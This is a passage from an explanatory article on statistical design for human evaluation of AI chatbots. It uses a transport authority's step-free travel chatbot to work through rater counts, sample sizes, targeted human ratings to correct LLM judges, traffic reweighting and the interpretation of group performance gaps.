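With accuracy as the metric, having many items with one or two raters each generally worked best. The exception was a case with twelve possible answers, where it probably took many raters to establish the most common one. With total variation, having many raters per item always worked best. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of the research, concludes that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000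 ratings can be enough if they are split well between items and raters.

This advice suits a comparison of two models better than a search for weaknesses. At 80 raters per item, 500 ratings cover only six conversations, too few to show which subjects a chatbot handles badly. The simulation also treats raters as one population, so it doesn't indicate how many raters each group needs. Pandita and colleagues did not test their results on newly collected ratings. The best number of raters can also depend on the method of analysis. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), resampling the data differently reduced that number from 100 to 40 for two other measures.

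Earlier research is also mixed on whether to collect more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable system rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

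The transport authority needs each design at a different stage. In the shared sample, it needed several raters from each group to see a group gap on individual replies. If 80% of wheelchair users would reject a reply, at least two out of three raters from that group will reject it about 90% of the time, whereas a single rater will reject it only 80% of the time. The confirmation test only estimates average failure rates, so it is better to use many different replies with one rater each.

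### How many ratings the test needs

The authority wants to know whether wheelchair users get worse answers to step-free requests than other travellers do. It decides that a difference between failure rates of 45% and 30% would be serious, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. At the 5% significance level, the number of independent ratings in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

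where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 160 ratings per group. If the rates were 45% and 39%, it would be about 1,060. The difference would be two and a half times smaller, but the authority would need more than six times as many ratings because the formula divides by its square.

These numbers assume that every rating comes from a different person. A strict rater is strict about many replies, so 20 ratings from one person contain less information than 20 from different people. If each person gives m ratings and the correlation between two ratings by the same person is ρ, the authority has to multiply the sample size by

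1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The larger difference then requires 464 ratings per group, from 24 people, and the smaller one about 3,070, from 154 people. By the same arithmetic, Kohli's nine LLM judges amounted to about two effective votes. The arithmetic also means that extra ratings cannot make up for too few people. With this correlation, twelve raters supply the equivalent of at most 120 independent ratings, however many replies they judge.

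The multiplier would be smaller if everyone rated both groups' requests, as in the dialect study's comparison of three kinds of reply. But travellers with luggage might not notice that a route is impossible in a wheelchair, so the authority accepts the larger multiplier.

It divides the 8,000 ratings like this:

| Purpose | Replies | Ratings per reply | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sample | 400 | 12 | 4,800 |
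| Wheelchair users' step-free requests | 480 | 1 | 480 |
| Other travellers' step-free requests | 480 | 1 | 480 |
| Ordinary requests | 960 | 1 | 960 |
| New test after a fix | 960 | 1 | 960 |
| Anchor items and replacement of careless raters | | | 320 |

The authority spends 60% of the money on the shared sample because it didn't know where to look. It could spend less on that sample if it already had complaints about step-free trips. It cannot afford the about 6,100 ratings needed to detect the smaller gap of six points, so a gap that size will remain possible even if the test finds no significant difference.

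### Sending human ratings where a model is least accurate

An LLM judge could rate all the chatbot's replies cheaply, leaving people to correct its mistakes. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) introduces Perspective-Driven Inference, a method for deciding which human ratings to buy. It estimates the average rating that each demographic group would give to a collection of texts.

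A language model first rates everything. The researchers then collect some human ratings at random and train another model to predict, from a rater's demographics, how far the language model's rating will be from that person's. They collect more ratings from the groups where they expect large errors, and update the predictions after each batch. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

group average = average of the model's ratings + weighted average of (human rating − model's rating)

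The second term uses the items that people rated to correct the model's bias. Each rated item gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of selection. Without these weights, the types of rater that the method deliberately selected more often would have too much influence.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested this on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with 200 human ratings out of 1,000. In both tasks, GPT-5.2 was least accurate for people aged 50 and over. The table compares the method with a baseline that chooses human ratings at random and applies the same kind of correction. Errors are in percentage points.

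| Task | Ratings from people 50 and over: targeted / random | Error for that group: targeted / random | Average error across age groups: targeted / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 12.2 / 9.2 | 11.2 / 13.6 | 7.1 / 6.4 |
| Offensiveness | 25.8 / 21.6 | 5.2 / 5.6 | 6.0 / 3.9 |

Targeting helped the group that the model represented worst, but increased the average error across groups. The younger groups lost only one or two ratings each, so most of their extra error probably came from the uneven weights. Having human ratings mattered more than how the researchers chose them. For offensiveness, GPT-5.2 on its own was off by at least 24 points for people aged 50 and over, even when prompted to adopt the rater's demographic profile.

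Targeting can help only if the model's errors vary by group. Mehrotra and colleagues checked three more datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech, and found no significant variation in error between groups after correcting for the number of tests. They did not run the method on the irony and hate-speech data because they expected no advantage over random selection. On the sarcasm data, where the gaps were largest, the method collected 38% more ratings from Black raters, the group for which the model had the most error. The error for that group fell only from 8.7 to 8.2 points, while the average across ethnic groups rose from 8.6 to 9.5.

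They recommend using the first random batch to check whether errors vary by group. If the transport authority's LLM judge misjudges replies to wheelchair users much more often than other replies, it makes sense to collect more ratings from wheelchair users. Otherwise, random selection is simpler and usually at least as accurate. Either way, the method estimates averages for groups the developer has already chosen, so it doesn't find the failure region.

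### Correcting for a deliberately difficult test

In the confirmation test, 45% of replies to wheelchair users' step-free requests fail, compared with 30% for other travellers. The two groups are about equally strict on the anchor items. Wheelchair users send two-thirds of all step-free requests, so the region's overall failure rate is 40%, compared with 10% for ordinary requests.

Half the test consists of step-free requests, but they make up only 10% of traffic. Averaging the two halves would give a failure rate of 25%:

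0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

Weighting each half by its share of traffic gives the true rate:

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary requests, because they have nine times the weight. After allowing for correlation among ratings from the same person, the 95% interval for the overall rate is about 10% to 16%. More step-free requests would hardly narrow this interval.

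The weights depend on an accurate count of step-free requests. If these made up only 5% of traffic, the overall rate would be 11.5%. A classifier that recognises step-free requests by the word "lift" would miss people who ask how to avoid the escalator, so the authority should have people label a random sample of traffic. It should also compare the test requests with real ones, because people who write requests for a study may ask harder questions than they would on their way to work.

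The overall failure rate doesn't show how much worse the service is for wheelchair users. Suppose they send one request in nine and 60% of their requests are for step-free trips. If their ordinary requests fail as often as everyone else's, the chatbot fails them 31% of the time and other passengers about 11%. This gap, measured on each group's own requests, is a quality-of-service disparity. Fixing step-free trips would remove nearly all of it but lower the overall failure rate only from 13% to 10%, so a team that tracked only the overall rate might give the fix low priority.

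### Why a confirmed gap need not reveal its cause

The gap between 45% and 30% shows that wheelchair users get worse answers to step-free requests, but it doesn't show why. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) examines this problem for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient will fall ill. It shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups that differ in relevant ways.

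A model can be less accurate for one group than for another for several reasons, and each calls for a different response. The same facts may predict the outcome equally well in both groups, but one group may have more of the difficult cases. The same facts may predict different outcomes in the two groups because of something the data don't record. A disease may be more common in one group, or equally common but with different symptoms.

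To test an explanation, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues reweight the whole population to match one group on a chosen characteristic, then compare performance again. For the transport chatbot, the number of changes is an obvious characteristic to try. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Wheelchair users | Other travellers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of step-free requests that need a change | 80% | 20% |
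| Failure rate when the trip needs a change | 50% | 50% |
| Failure rate when it does not | 25% | 25% |
| Overall failure rate | 45% | 30% |

The chatbot does equally well for both groups on each type of trip. If 80% of the other travellers' requests also needed a change, their failure rate would also be 45%, so the number of changes accounts for the whole difference.

The chatbot may still have a problem. Wheelchair users may need more changes because few stations have lifts, but they receive worse answers whatever the reason. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues also warn that this kind of comparison can't distinguish cases that are difficult for any model from cases that this model handles badly. A chatbot that ignored lifts at every interchange could pass the adjusted comparison, because it would fail both groups equally often on trips with a change.

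In other data, adjusting for recorded characteristics may leave much of the gap unexplained. When the researchers compared racial and ethnic groups in US census data, these characteristics explained more of the difference in performance for predictions of income than for predictions of enrolment in public health insurance. An unexplained difference suggests that something else matters, but does not identify it.

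Recent traffic is also subject to selection bias. If some wheelchair users stopped using the chatbot after getting bad answers, the sample will contain too few requests from wheelchair users, and perhaps only the easier ones. Reweighting the remaining requests can't correct for this unless the authority knows or assumes something about who left. Interviews with former users would help provide that information.

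Experiments can narrow down the cause further. The authority can give the chatbot an up-to-date list of working lifts and run the same step-free requests again. If failures on trips with a change fall from 50% to 20%, missing information caused much of the problem. The authority can also rewrite wheelchair users' requests in other travellers' words, keeping the stations and times the same, to see whether the chatbot misunderstands terms such as "level boarding". Once developers have used these requests to improve the chatbot, its results on them no longer give a fair estimate of how well it works, so the final check needs the 960 new requests and ratings that the authority set aside.
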